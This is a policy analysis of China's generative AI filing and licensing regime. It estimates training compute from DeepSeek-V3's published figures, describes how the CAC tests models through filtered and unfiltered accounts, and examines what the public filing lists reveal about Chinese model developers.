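The university may have copied its fields on training chips from the CAC's form as well. The CAC's form has an item on inference computing resources (推理算力资源), and the university's has one on training computing resources (训练算力资源). A form with only one question about compute would have little need to specify which kind, so the word "inference" suggests that the CAC's form has a matching item on training elsewhere, probably in the section on model development. But the university may instead have adapted the inference item, since it has its own reasons to track where its researchers rent computing power.

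The CAC's form therefore probably has a field for training chips, but this is an inference from the wording of two documents. If the field exists, providers have told the regulator roughly what hardware they used for each filed model they trained themselves. If it doesn't, officials would have to rely on the security assessment report, which no longer has to cover chips.

### What an official could calculate

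DeepSeek-V3 illustrates what a leading developer could enter if it had to fill in fields like Peking University's, because DeepSeek published unusually complete figures when it released the model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which took 2.788 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour).

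The usual approximation, six times the active parameters times the tokens, gives the compute:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The chip-hours give the length of the run. Dividing 2.788 million by 2,048 chips gives about 1,361 hours, or 57 days. The two results can then check each other. If 2.788 million chip-hours produced 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is a third of the H800's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, an ordinary rate for a large run. (About 4% of the chip-hours went to later stages of training that the approximation doesn't count, which is too little to change the picture.)

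An official with only the university's form would see the 2,048 Nvidia chips and 14.8 trillion tokens, but not the training duration or the parameter count. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, the same chips could have done very different amounts of work depending on how long they ran.

| Length of a run on 2,048 H800 chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 57 days (DeepSeek-V3) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
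| 180 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 365 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The number of tokens narrows this down only if the official can guess the size of the model. With 14.8 trillion tokens and this cluster, each billion active parameters adds about a day and a half to the run, so a model with 20 billion active parameters would take a month and one with 100 billion about five months. The form includes neither the duration of the run nor the number of active parameters, either of which would remove the need to guess.

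For an open-weight model such as V3, the official can look up the parameter count, since DeepSeek published the model's parameters. The estimate should use the 37 billion active parameters, because using the full 671 billion would make it eighteen times too high. For a closed model, there is no published count to use. Some local governments do consider parameter counts. Cui and colleagues report that Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, bases its cash reward for filed models partly on how many parameters they have.

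Knowing only the chip maker also leaves the chips' speed uncertain. Nvidia sold both the H800 and the later H20 in China, and a company with 2,048 of either could correctly enter "2,048 chips, Nvidia", although the H800 is nearly seven times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. It is also unclear which chips to count. A company might enter the number used in its final pre-training run, the most it had working on the model at any time, or the total in its data centre.

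The token count has a similar problem. The form records how much data the team has, but developers sometimes train on the same data more than once. Training three times on five trillion tokens takes as much compute as training once on fifteen trillion. Counts of images and hours of video are even harder to convert into tokens, because each model divides them differently.

Even so, the number of chips is useful because it puts an upper limit on the size of a training run. At V3's training speed, 2,048 H800s would need almost five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so an official who trusted the entry could rule out a run of that size. If two developers with similar products reported 2,000 and 50,000 chips, the official would know which of them to ask for more detail.

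With all four figures, an official could also catch some false reports. If DeepSeek had reported half its real number of chips and left the other figures unchanged, each chip would appear to have run at two-thirds of its 16-bit maximum, which is suspiciously efficient for a large cluster. The official would still have to ask about the number format, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that doubles the maximum. Halving the token count would be harder to catch, because the run would only look inefficient, as many honestly reported runs do. An official with only the chip and token counts could not check efficiency at all.

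V3 is useful here because its figures are complete, but by late 2026 it was a modest run. Other Chinese models from 2025 were of a similar size. The published figures for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens) give about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and those for the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series (22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens) give about 4.8 × 10²⁴. American developers were already far ahead. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is roughly 150 times as much as V3. DeepSeek's cluster would have needed more than twenty years to train Grok 4. A growing share of the compute in recent runs also goes to reinforcement learning (fine-tuning that rewards good answers). The approximation for pre-training leaves this out, and so would a form that counts only the tokens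 in a dataset.

Chip-hours would cover both kinds of training, regardless of model size or how often the developer reused its data. Chinese companies can produce such records when officials ask for them. To claim a computing subsidy in Shanghai, a company fills in a log from the city's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济信息化委) with each job's parameters, tokens, chip model, chips used, and start and end times.

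## How officials test models and check what firms declare

Officials question a model before they accept its filing, so they see firsthand how it answers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials also check what the company declares about its data and chips. Companies rarely discuss the review in public, and Bit Wise found no official information on what the tests contain.

### From first contact to filing number

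Guangzhou's guide divides the procedure into six steps:

1. The company contacts the CAC's office in its province and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares the papers, following the form and the points that officials will assess.
3. It carries out its own safety assessment, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the papers and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it forwards the filing to the CAC in Beijing. Otherwise it tells the company what to change, and the company revises its papers or adjusts the model and submits again.
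6. The CAC reviews the papers a second time and makes its own technical review. A company that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails has to file again.

Failing at the central stage is worse for a company than failing at the provincial stage, so companies have good reason to settle problems with the provincial office first. In step 3, companies run the safety standard's tests on their own models. They may hire an outside agency to do this, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody did.

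The people Bit Wise consulted in 2024 described a less orderly process. Some said provincial offices tested models themselves, while others said the offices only passed the papers to Beijing. They also disagreed about whether a company starts a model filing itself or waits for the CAC to request one after the easier algorithm filing. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced its tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. If the CAC did outsource them, its officials may see little of a model beyond what those agencies report.

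An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described the review to the Financial Times in a July 2024 article, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. The CAC sent a special team, which did the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time without learning exactly why, so its staff asked other companies what had worked for them. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and 01.AI, which are among China's leading developers, had to go through the same review.

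This evidence is limited and getting old. Bit Wise spoke to "several" lawyers between April and June 2024, and the newspapers relied on a handful of anonymous people that July. The CAC had accepted 190 services by August 2024 and 1,245 by the end of October 2026, so about 85% of them were accepted after the interviews. The lawyers warned that the procedure could change within three months. Official documents such as Guangzhou's guide are more reliable on the outline of the review, but they don't describe how thoroughly anyone carries it out.

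### Test accounts with and without the filter

A public chatbot normally has at least two layers of protection. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline some requests. Separate software, which Guangzhou's guide calls the review policy (审核策略), screens the user's question and the model's answer with keyword lists and classifiers. A reader of Bit Wise's explainer described watching DeepSeek's chatbot start to answer a sensitive question and then delete the whole answer, evidently because the filter removed what the model had written.

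Guangzhou's guide requires the company to provide details of its API and two kinds of test account: filtered accounts, which show what the public would see, and unfiltered accounts, which show how the model behaves by itself. An official can put the same forbidden question to both to see whether the model itself refuses or the filter blocks the answer.

| Filtered account | Unfiltered account | Likely explanation |
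|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | The model has learned to refuse |
| Refuses | Answers | The model can answer, and only the filter stops it |
| Answers | Answers | Neither layer caught the question |

The second result matters most if the company later releases the model's parameters or sells access to it without the filter. API access also makes large tests practical, because software can send thousands of questions and collect the answers. The Financial Times reported that officials tested models in batches.

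The unfiltered account is the most valuable part of the filing for a state interested in frontier models, because an official could use it to find out whether the model can write working malware or plan an attack on a computer network. But nobody who has described the tests mentions such questions. Also, the model behind the account has already been fine-tuned, so an official may get a refusal even if the underlying model has the ability and another developer could bring it out with further training.

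An official could also find clues about training. If the model reproduces long passages of a novel when given the first line, the developer probably trained it on the novel or on pages that quote it. If the model can describe an event from March without searching the web, its training continued after that event. If it identifies itself as a rival's chatbot, the developer may have trained it on that chatbot's answers, although ordinary web pages now contain enough chatbot text to have the same effect. Such clues can expose a false declaration, but their absence doesn't confirm that a declaration is true, since a model reproduces very little of what it was trained on. They also don't show how many chips the developer used.

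### How long the review takes

Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which analyzes more than 6,000 Chinese filing records up to November 2025, estimates that the review takes two to five months for a model that a company trained or fine-tuned, and two to three months for a product that uses an existing model unchanged. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, new filings for trained or fine-tuned models surged about six months later, and new filings for products using existing models surged after about three. These gaps fit Qian's estimates, but they include the time companies spent building their products, so they measure the review only roughly.

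Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They credited one-to-one guidance, which had helped companies complete 54 model filings and 43 registrations. By then the city had 216 filed models, the most in the country. The officials were reporting on their own performance and did not say when they start counting. Beijing tests a model before it gives the applicant the form, so an average counted from the form would leave out part of the wait.

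Even two months is about as long as DeepSeek-V3's training run, so a developer could pre-train one model while officials review the previous one.

The CAC has sped up while handling many more filings. It accepted 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). That was about 20 a month in 2024, and the average since then has been about 43. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling with the volume and was considering a full review only for higher-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing process and reduce its cost to companies. Application registration has reduced the CAC's workload somewhat, though it sorts products by whose model they use, not by risk. The CAC may also have hired more testers or automated its tests, but it is equally possible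 that each model now gets less attention. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

### Registration or licence

Bit Wise describes a disagreement among scholars of Chinese AI policy over whether this process is registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Sheehan argued that regulators "began treating the registration process more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

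Zhang's description fits the text of the Interim Measures, which require filing and never mention permission, but Sheehan's better fits what happens in practice. The Hangzhou company could not launch until it had passed its second audit. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) reprints a July 2024 Wall Street Journal passage reporting that most generative models needed the CAC's approval before release. Guangzhou's guide is better evidence than the company's case or the newspaper report, because it is an official document and provides for a model to fail at both levels. The procedure is in effect a licence, since an applicant can fail it and may not operate without it.

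*China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reported in December 2025 that chatbots still had to pass an ideological test before going public. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services that run on phones had completed their filings, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. One of them was Apple Intelligence, which Apple had offered in the United States since October 2024. The filing may not explain the whole delay, but it shows that even a company of Apple's size needed a filing number.

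Zhang is right that officials want companies to pass. They let a company that fails try again, and in Beijing they coach applicants individually. Singer and Sheehan link the rising number of approvals to the government's growing confidence that it can control what chatbots say. They also suggest that officials may worry less about a chatbot's slip, which only one user sees, than about a viral post.

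The licence covers only services for the public. Bit Wise heard that officials interpret "public" fairly broadly and sometimes include products for business customers. But it expected the review to push some companies towards serving businesses, or towards launching abroad while they wait for a Chinese filing number. A company that did either could have a very capable model in use for months before the CAC tested it.

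### What officials check and what they take on trust

Officials test a model's answers directly and seem to be strict about it. The technology company NetEase reported that provincial offices often demand more than the safety standard requires. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to have the model refuse at least 97% of the questions it should refuse, compared with 95% in the standard.

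NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits if customers expect a hard test. But the Wall Street Journal's sources described even larger demands, with 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers are safe and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline. About half of the questions it should decline concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. All of these figures exceed the standard, but they differ so much that requirements probably vary between provinces or companies.

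There is much less evidence that officials check training data. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* and Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* both relay the Financial Times and list training data and safety processes among the things the CAC's auditors examined. The auditors may have opened the datasets or only read the company's description of them. The relayed wording isn't very reliable. For example, Asia Business Daily's version of the Hangzhou employee's story says the auditors "monitored meetings" rather than that they sat in a conference room.

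Officials could check a company's data directly, on a small scale, if the company gave them access. Two people spending ten seconds on each item could read a random sample of 4,000 items, the standard's minimum, in less than a day. This would give them a fair idea of how much forbidden material the data contained. But they could sample only the data that the company showed them, and nobody in these accounts describes officials doing such a check.

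Companies could therefore hide data fairly easily. L-Squared, an anonymous tech worker in Beijing whom Bit Wise cites, argues that companies may train on data that breaks the rules and conceal it from regulators. A company might list its licensed and filtered sources and leave out a collection of pirated books. The company chooses the assessor and supplies the records, so regulators would discover the omission only if somebody disclosed it or the model reproduced text from the books. Bit Wise gives no documented case, and L-Squared is a single source, but the lawyers' doubts about enforcing the traceability rules lend the claim some support.

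Companies also have a motive, because developers struggle to find enough good text that meets the rules. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba asked regulators to take a more open attitude to training data and shift more of the control to the model's output. Regulators seem to have ended up close to that position in practice, whatever the standard requires. This is reasonable from their point of view. If their main worry is what chatbots tell the public, a model that answers acceptably has passed the test that matters, even if its data records are incomplete.

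Checks on hardware seem to be weaker still. None of the lawyers, employees or officials in these accounts mentions anyone verifying which chips a company used or how long a training run lasted. The CAC team that visited the Hangzhou company's office could presumably have asked for the training logs.

It is unclear whether the officials would have understood the logs. The best-known evidence that they might not is a meeting with the CAC in which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors. However, Sheehan and Du repeated that story from another report in December 2022, so the meeting took place before the CAC had reviewed any chatbots under the Interim Measures. Singer and Sheehan argue that the early algorithm rules gave regulators practical experience with AI companies and taught them what information was useful. By 2024 the CAC had specialised teams for auditing models, and these teams have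 had plenty of practice at questioning chatbots, which requires a good knowledge of political taboos. But reconstructing a training run from its logs requires engineers who have managed one, and there is no public sign that the CAC employs such engineers for this purpose.

### Beijing's registration centre

The Beijing Algorithm Registration Center, which opened in Mentougou district on 24 July 2024, offers both computing power and help with filings. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* describes it as the first of its kind in China. Its operator is the Beijing Ascend Artificial Intelligence Computing Center, which Huawei founded with local government bodies and which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.

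The centre advises companies on their filing papers for large models, but it doesn't replace the CAC's review. The registration in its name mainly concerns property rights in algorithms and data, which companies can record and trade. Baichuan, iFlytek and ModelBest were among the first to register algorithms there. Under the city's rules for registering data rights, an applicant gives the dataset's name, sources, structure and update frequency, and samples of the data. The samples in particular could help officials check a company's declarations, but a company is unlikely to register data it wants to hide.

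The link with computing may matter more, because any operator of a computing centre can see which customer runs a job, on how many chips and for how long. If a developer trained its model at the Ascend centre and also got help there with its filing, the operator would have nearly all the information needed to estimate the training compute. The Jamestown Foundation does not report that the operator passes such records to the CAC.

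The centre was also too small for the largest training runs. In 2024 it had 500 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and planned to double this by the end of the year. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had a theoretical maximum of about 2,000 petaflops. If both figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, the centre had about a quarter of that cluster's capacity.

### The 2026 clean-up campaign

The review covers only companies that submit their models. To find the others, the CAC relies on inspections and periodic campaigns. On 30 April 2026 it announced a four-month campaign against AI misuse, which would also check whether companies had completed filings for their large models, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In the first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to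 the CAC's July 2026 statement.

The CAC did not say how many of the 14,000 products were unfiled services. Missing filings came first on its list of targets, but the list also included weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful or misleading material in the data that models use. The 14,000 figure is more than six times the roughly 2,200 model filings and registrations that officials had accepted by October 2026. If most of the products had been services that needed their own filing, the regime would have missed the great majority of the market.

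More likely, many were agents, small chatbots that users set up on a platform by giving an existing model instructions and a name. Such an agent would normally rely on the platform's model and filing. The previous year's campaign supports this reading. By June 2025 officials in Shanghai alone had taken down about 2,700 agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Nine days later, CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) put the national total at more than 3,500 products. If the two counts use the same definitions, Shanghai's agents made up most of that total.

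The campaign has probably made it harder to run an unfiled public service. Huawei added a check for filings and labels to its app store. In Shanghai, a launched product must display which filed model it uses, according to Cailian Press' *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). This lets officials and competitors compare the product with the public list.

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that officials dealt with more than 2,400 further websites and apps and over 49,000 accounts in the second phase. The example cases in the CAC's September statement included faked disaster footage, impersonations of public figures and sexual content from chatbot agents, but none concerned a missing filing.

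The first phase did address training data. Shanghai's plan for the campaign listed the safety of training data among its targets, and the CAC reported that officials nationwide had removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules. The office in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, also included training data among the problems it told companies to correct. The CAC's statement does not mention whether officials in Zhejiang examined the data. The corrections it describes were better recognition of what a text means and frequent repeat testing, which have more to do with a model's answers than with its training data.

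## What the public lists show about who builds models

Outsiders can read the CAC's lists of the services that passed, but they can't read the filing papers or watch the tests. The CAC published its first list of model filings on 2 April 2024, according to DataGuidance. Researchers have counted the entries on this list and in the older algorithm register to learn who builds AI in China and where.

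### The official count

| Date | Model filings accepted so far | Application registrations so far |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| July 2025 | More than 490 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

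All of these numbers originate with the CAC. Cui (2025) reported most of the early ones in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gives the March 2025 total. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers the end of that year. The February 2026 totals are in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the April totals add to those the 72 filings and 49 registrations it reported for the next two months. The summer totals come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest totals come from the CAC's November notice.

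The CAC accepted 37 model filings a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations, which cover products that call someone else's model, have lately grown even faster. In September and October 2026, provincial offices registered 224 of these products, while the CAC accepted 133 model filings. Four of the 133 were for unusual services, three that run on phones and one chatbot that imitates a human companion.

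In every period the new total is exactly the old one plus the new filings. Providers are supposed to cancel a filing when they close a service, so either none has done so in three years or, much more likely, the CAC leaves closed services in the total. The figure of 1,245 is therefore the number of approvals to date, and the number of services in operation must be lower.

The CAC recorded a change to only one of more than 1,100 existing filings in September and October. That change may have been the extension of Apple Intelligence that Yicai reported in early November, which needed no new training run. Developers surely updated many of the other models during those two months, so the published changes don't show how often companies retrain.

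### Why other totals are several times larger

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 registered generative AI tools in China in April 2025, about ten times the CAC's count of model filings. Trivium, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, combined 3,234 synthetic media entries from the algorithm register with 505 entries from the newer generative AI lists. The 505 entries alone exceed the 346 model filings that the CAC had accepted by the end of March. Trivium probably included application registrations, which had passed 100 by the end of 2024 and were growing by more than two dozen a month.

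Algorithm filings dominate any combined total because the CAC releases them in large batches. The batch reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) had 487 entries. By then, the CAC had accepted fewer than 200 model filings in total. Combining the lists also counts some products more than once. Baidu's chatbot, for example, has a model filing and two algorithm filings.

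The more than 6,000 records Qian worked with in November 2025 can be explained by adding together three kinds of record. About 5,080 of the algorithm filings that Pi and colleagues counted that month were for generative products. By the end of the year there were also 748 model filings and 435 application registrations, which brings the total to about 6,260. Only about one record in eight in a dataset like Qian's is therefore a model filing.

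| Study | Records | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivium China | 3,739 (April 2025) | Generative algorithm filings and the newer generative AI lists |
| Qian | More than 6,000 (November 2025) | The same two groups, seven months later |
| Pi and colleagues | 5,822 (November 2025) | Algorithm filings only, including recommendation algorithms |

Trivium added information that the CAC doesn't publish. It matched subsidiaries to their parent companies, searched state databases in batches for government ties, and used DeepSeek's chatbot to assign each tool to an industry. It then checked a sample of the results, including 500 of the industry labels, and called its findings preliminary. Qian built partly on Trivium's dataset and warns that the newer data also contain gaps and errors. Because Trivium and Qian share some data, agreement between them isn't fully independent confirmation.

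### More entries, more products

Trivium found 66 entries for Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, the most of any group, 37 for the games and internet company NetEase, and three each for the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Trivium rejects the idea that these counts measure the ability to train models. A company with many apps files many times, even if all the apps depend on one model. Alibaba's entries include a customer service chatbot for its shopping site Tmall, a tool that writes minutes of video meetings, a program that generates dance videos and an assistant for restaurants on its food delivery platform.

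The counts also depend on what a researcher treats as one company. Trivium counted whole corporate groups where it could, while Pi and colleagues counted each legal entity separately.

| Company | Trivium China (whole group, April 2025) | Pi and colleagues (single entity, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Ant | 66 | Not in the top five |
| Tencent | 52 | 33 |
| Baidu | 24 | 19 |
| ByteDance | 20 | 23 |
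| SenseTime | 19 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |

Alibaba drops out of the top five in the second column because it files through so many subsidiaries. DeepSeek's two figures are compatible if it has two algorithm filings and one entry on the newer list, which Pi and colleagues did not count.

The difference is even bigger for state-owned companies. Trivium attributed 41 entries to the telecoms operator China Mobile. Seven months later, Qian counted only the models on the generative AI list that China Mobile had developed, and found three.

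Pi and colleagues argue that the algorithm register reveals the structure of the industry even though each entry contains little information. They found that 76% of the 3,787 registered entities had filed only one algorithm, and they describe repeat filings as concentrated among a few technology leaders. That description overstates the concentration, since the top five entities together hold 105 entries, less than 2% of the total. Chinese AI therefore looks extremely dispersed in the filings. Large training runs must be far more concentrated, because they need thousands of chips working together and few companies have them.

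The same problem weakens one of Qian's main conclusions. Qian argues that most leading Chinese developers are pursuing specialised commercial products and haven't converged on large general models, and bases this partly on algorithm filings that cover shopping, entertainment, office software and virtual humans for livestreams. The filings do show that these companies sell many kinds of product. But a developer could build all of its products from one general model that used nearly all its compute, so the variety in its filings doesn't show that its training is varied.

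### Models trained and models adapted

Trivium found the Chinese term for "large model" in 971 of its 3,739 entries, but this is a poor measure of how many large models China has because it depends on what companies choose to call their products. For example, Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao, has a "logistics large model" on the list, but the entry doesn't show whether Cainiao pre-trained it or adapted Alibaba's Qwen.

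Trivium suspects that most of the 971 are lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta's Llama. It didn't test this, but Beijing has since published figures that support part of it. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), companies developed 92 of the city's 201 filed models independently and fine-tuned the other 109, more than half, from models already on file.

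The true share is probably higher. Beijing's two categories add up to the full 201, so any model fine-tuned from an unfiled foreign model would have to count as "independently developed". Companies also have a commercial reason to describe their work as independent, and the city doesn't define the word. Ninety-two is best read as an upper limit on the number of models Beijing companies trained from scratch, and several of those may come from the same developer.

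Trivium tried to find the serious developers another way, using the algorithm register, which shows whether a company offers its algorithm to other businesses or only to consumers. Trivium reasons that a company selling API access to its model is more likely to have built one than a company with a single face-swapping app. This filter cut the list to 1,104 tools belonging to about 650 companies. It makes sense but is still too loose, since a company can fine-tune Qwen and sell access to the result. It would also miss a laboratory whose only public product was a consumer chatbot.

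The company on an entry may also have done little of the training itself. PetroChina, the state oil company, filed a 70-billion-parameter model called Kunlun, but state media say China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped develop it. The dairy company Mengniu filed MengniuGPT, a nutrition adviser that it says it built with technology partners. State Grid's research institute filed a model for managing electricity and later announced that it would improve the model by distillation, which means training it on DeepSeek's outputs. The public fields name none of these partners, so a reader who relied on them would mistake the filers for the only developers and miss some of the firms that did the engineering.

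### State and private developers

Trivium counts 834 of the 3,739 entries, or about 22%, as belonging to organisations with ties to the state. This broad category includes state-owned companies, government laboratories, state media, firms owned by public universities, and any private company in which a state investment fund holds shares. Trivium says many of these ties are only small minority stakes, so the figure is a poor estimate of state control. It is also only a rough measure of state involvement, because Trivium's searches produced some errors.

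Using the later data, Qian found that private companies had filed most of the models in every period since 2023, both those they had developed and those they had only deployed. State organisations were becoming more active but mostly built tools for particular fields. Five of the services Qian found were medical assistants from public hospitals, and seven were customer service assistants from state-controlled banks. Engineers at Tongji University filed CivilGPT, a model for their own discipline.

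The lists are good evidence that private firms run most of China's public AI services. They are weaker evidence about who trains models, because one disputed firm could matter more than hundreds of small entries. Trivium classes Huawei and ByteDance as private, and acknowledges that many would disagree. Counting both as state firms would add only 30 entries to the state total, raising its share by less than one percentage point, but would greatly increase the state's apparent share of the chips and engineers needed for a large training run.

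Some state laboratories do train large models. Trivium mentions a 200-billion-parameter model from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a 300-billion-parameter one from a company that the Chinese Academy of Sciences incubated. These sizes come from other sources, because the lists have no field for parameters. Qian points out that the lists leave out military research and models that organisations use only internally. Both omissions make the state's part in training look smaller than it is.

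Few foreign companies appear on the lists. Trivium identified 13 multinationals with a total of 19 entries, or 0.5% of all entries. Only the Australian design company Canva offered its tool to other businesses. The rest, such as IKEA with a shopping assistant, were adding AI to products they already sold.

### Five provinces and their rewards

Qian found that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for more than 80% of the models that organisations had developed or deployed. Trivium's figures for the same five add up to almost 80%, with 1,060 entries in Beijing. According to Yicai's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), Beijing had 279 model filings by 19 August 2026, about a quarter of the national total.

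Zhejiang, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, had 381 entries in Trivium's data, little more than a third of Beijing's number. The province ranks fourth by entries, although some of China's best-known models come from there.

The province on an entry is where the company filed, which gives little indication of where its chips are. A Beijing developer could train its model in Inner Mongolia and still appear under Beijing. Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia all host national data-centre hubs, partly because land and electricity are cheap there, but together they had 31 of the 3,739 entries.

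Local governments also pay companies to file. Qian reports that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offer one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for an algorithm filing, according to Pi and colleagues, which gives companies a reason to divide a product into several algorithms. Officials also benefit from a higher count, because they cite the number of local filings as a sign of innovation.

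Qian compares these rewards with the cost of training DeepSeek's R1, reportedly under $300,000, and with the $535,000 that MiniMax spent on rented computing for its M1 model. Both figures cover further training of an existing base model, which is what most companies on the list could afford. Pre-training a base model costs far more. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. The largest standard reward would cover only an eighth of that. It could pay for a modest fine-tuning project and leave the company a profit, but it would hardly affect a leading laboratory's plans. The payments are therefore likely to add many small, adapted models to the list and very few large ones.

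Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on almost 1,500 times as many tokens, so a company could meet the condition with a very small model.

Nobody knows how much the rewards have inflated the count. Qian notes that the regions with the most generous programmes also have the densest filings, but those regions would have had many filings anyway. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, estimated in August 2026 that five provinces produced more than 80% of the value of China's AI industry. Four of them are on Qian's list, with Shandong in place of Jiangsu. A better test would compare filings in a district like Xuhui before and after it raised its reward, which none of these studies did. Without that comparison, a sudden rise in one city's filings could reflect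 more developers, larger rewards or both.

### DeepSeek's entries, field by field

DeepSeek is a useful test of the lists because the public knows a lot about its training from other sources. The model list and the algorithm register together have eight kinds of public field.

| Public field | What it gives for DeepSeek | Use for following its training |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The DeepSeek brand, without a model version | None |
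| Company | The legal entity that filed | Probably identifies the developer |
| Province | Where that entity filed | None for the location of the chips |
| Category (algorithm register) | A generative service for users, or technology for other firms | A weak sign that the company has its own model |
| Product (algorithm register) | The app or website that uses the algorithm | None |
| Purpose (algorithm register) | A brief description of what the algorithm generates | Almost nothing about what the model can do |
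| Filing number | Mostly the place and date again | None |
| Date | When the CAC accepted or published the filing | The first filed model finished training before then |

The company field is the most informative. For DeepSeek, it leads to an organisation that trains its own models, but nothing in the entry distinguishes DeepSeek from Mengniu. The entry also omits High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek and bought its early computing clusters. An official or researcher who wanted to know who controlled the chips would have to check company ownership records.

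Filing numbers on the model list usually combine the province, the model's name in Latin letters and a date, as in Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, the number for a mathematics tutor. Numbers in the algorithm register are strings of digits that begin with a city district code. This code could help a researcher find the company's registered office, but most developers' registered offices are far from any large cluster.

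The date is more promising, because it sets a limit on when a training run ended. As Pi and colleagues point out, DeepSeek's first algorithm filing appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before its chatbot became famous. The model behind that filing must have existed by then. But DeepSeek didn't release V3 until December 2024 or R1 until January 2025, and neither led to a separate entry, so the date gives no information about the two models that made the company important. Nothing in the June entry suggested that DeepSeek, one of hundreds of companies filing that year, was about to overtake most of its rivals. Alibaba Cloud has since offered at least eight versions of DeepSeek's models, up to V4, but the model list still shows them under a single name.

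None of the eight fields covers the number or type of chips, the compute, the training data or when a training run started. DeepSeek has published more on these subjects than the CAC has, including technical figures for V3 and a document that explains its training methods to users. According to the South China Morning Post, the company described its pre-training data as mainly public internet material and data licensed from other firms, which it filtered for pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright violations.

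These disclosures also have gaps. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no points for explaining how it acquires its data, although it quotes a statement that the base version of V3 was trained only on web pages and e-books, without synthetic data. A regulator would want to know which ones. Still, DeepSeek's papers, unlike the CAC's lists, contain enough information to estimate V3's compute.

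The CAC collects far more than it publishes, so the public fields are sparse by choice. Pi and colleagues examined a British register of the government's own algorithmic tools, where departments must publish the model's architecture and describe the data behind it, including the quantity. It had only about eighty records by 2025, none for a private AI developer's own products, and nobody verifies what the departments write. But it shows that a public register can include fields about training.

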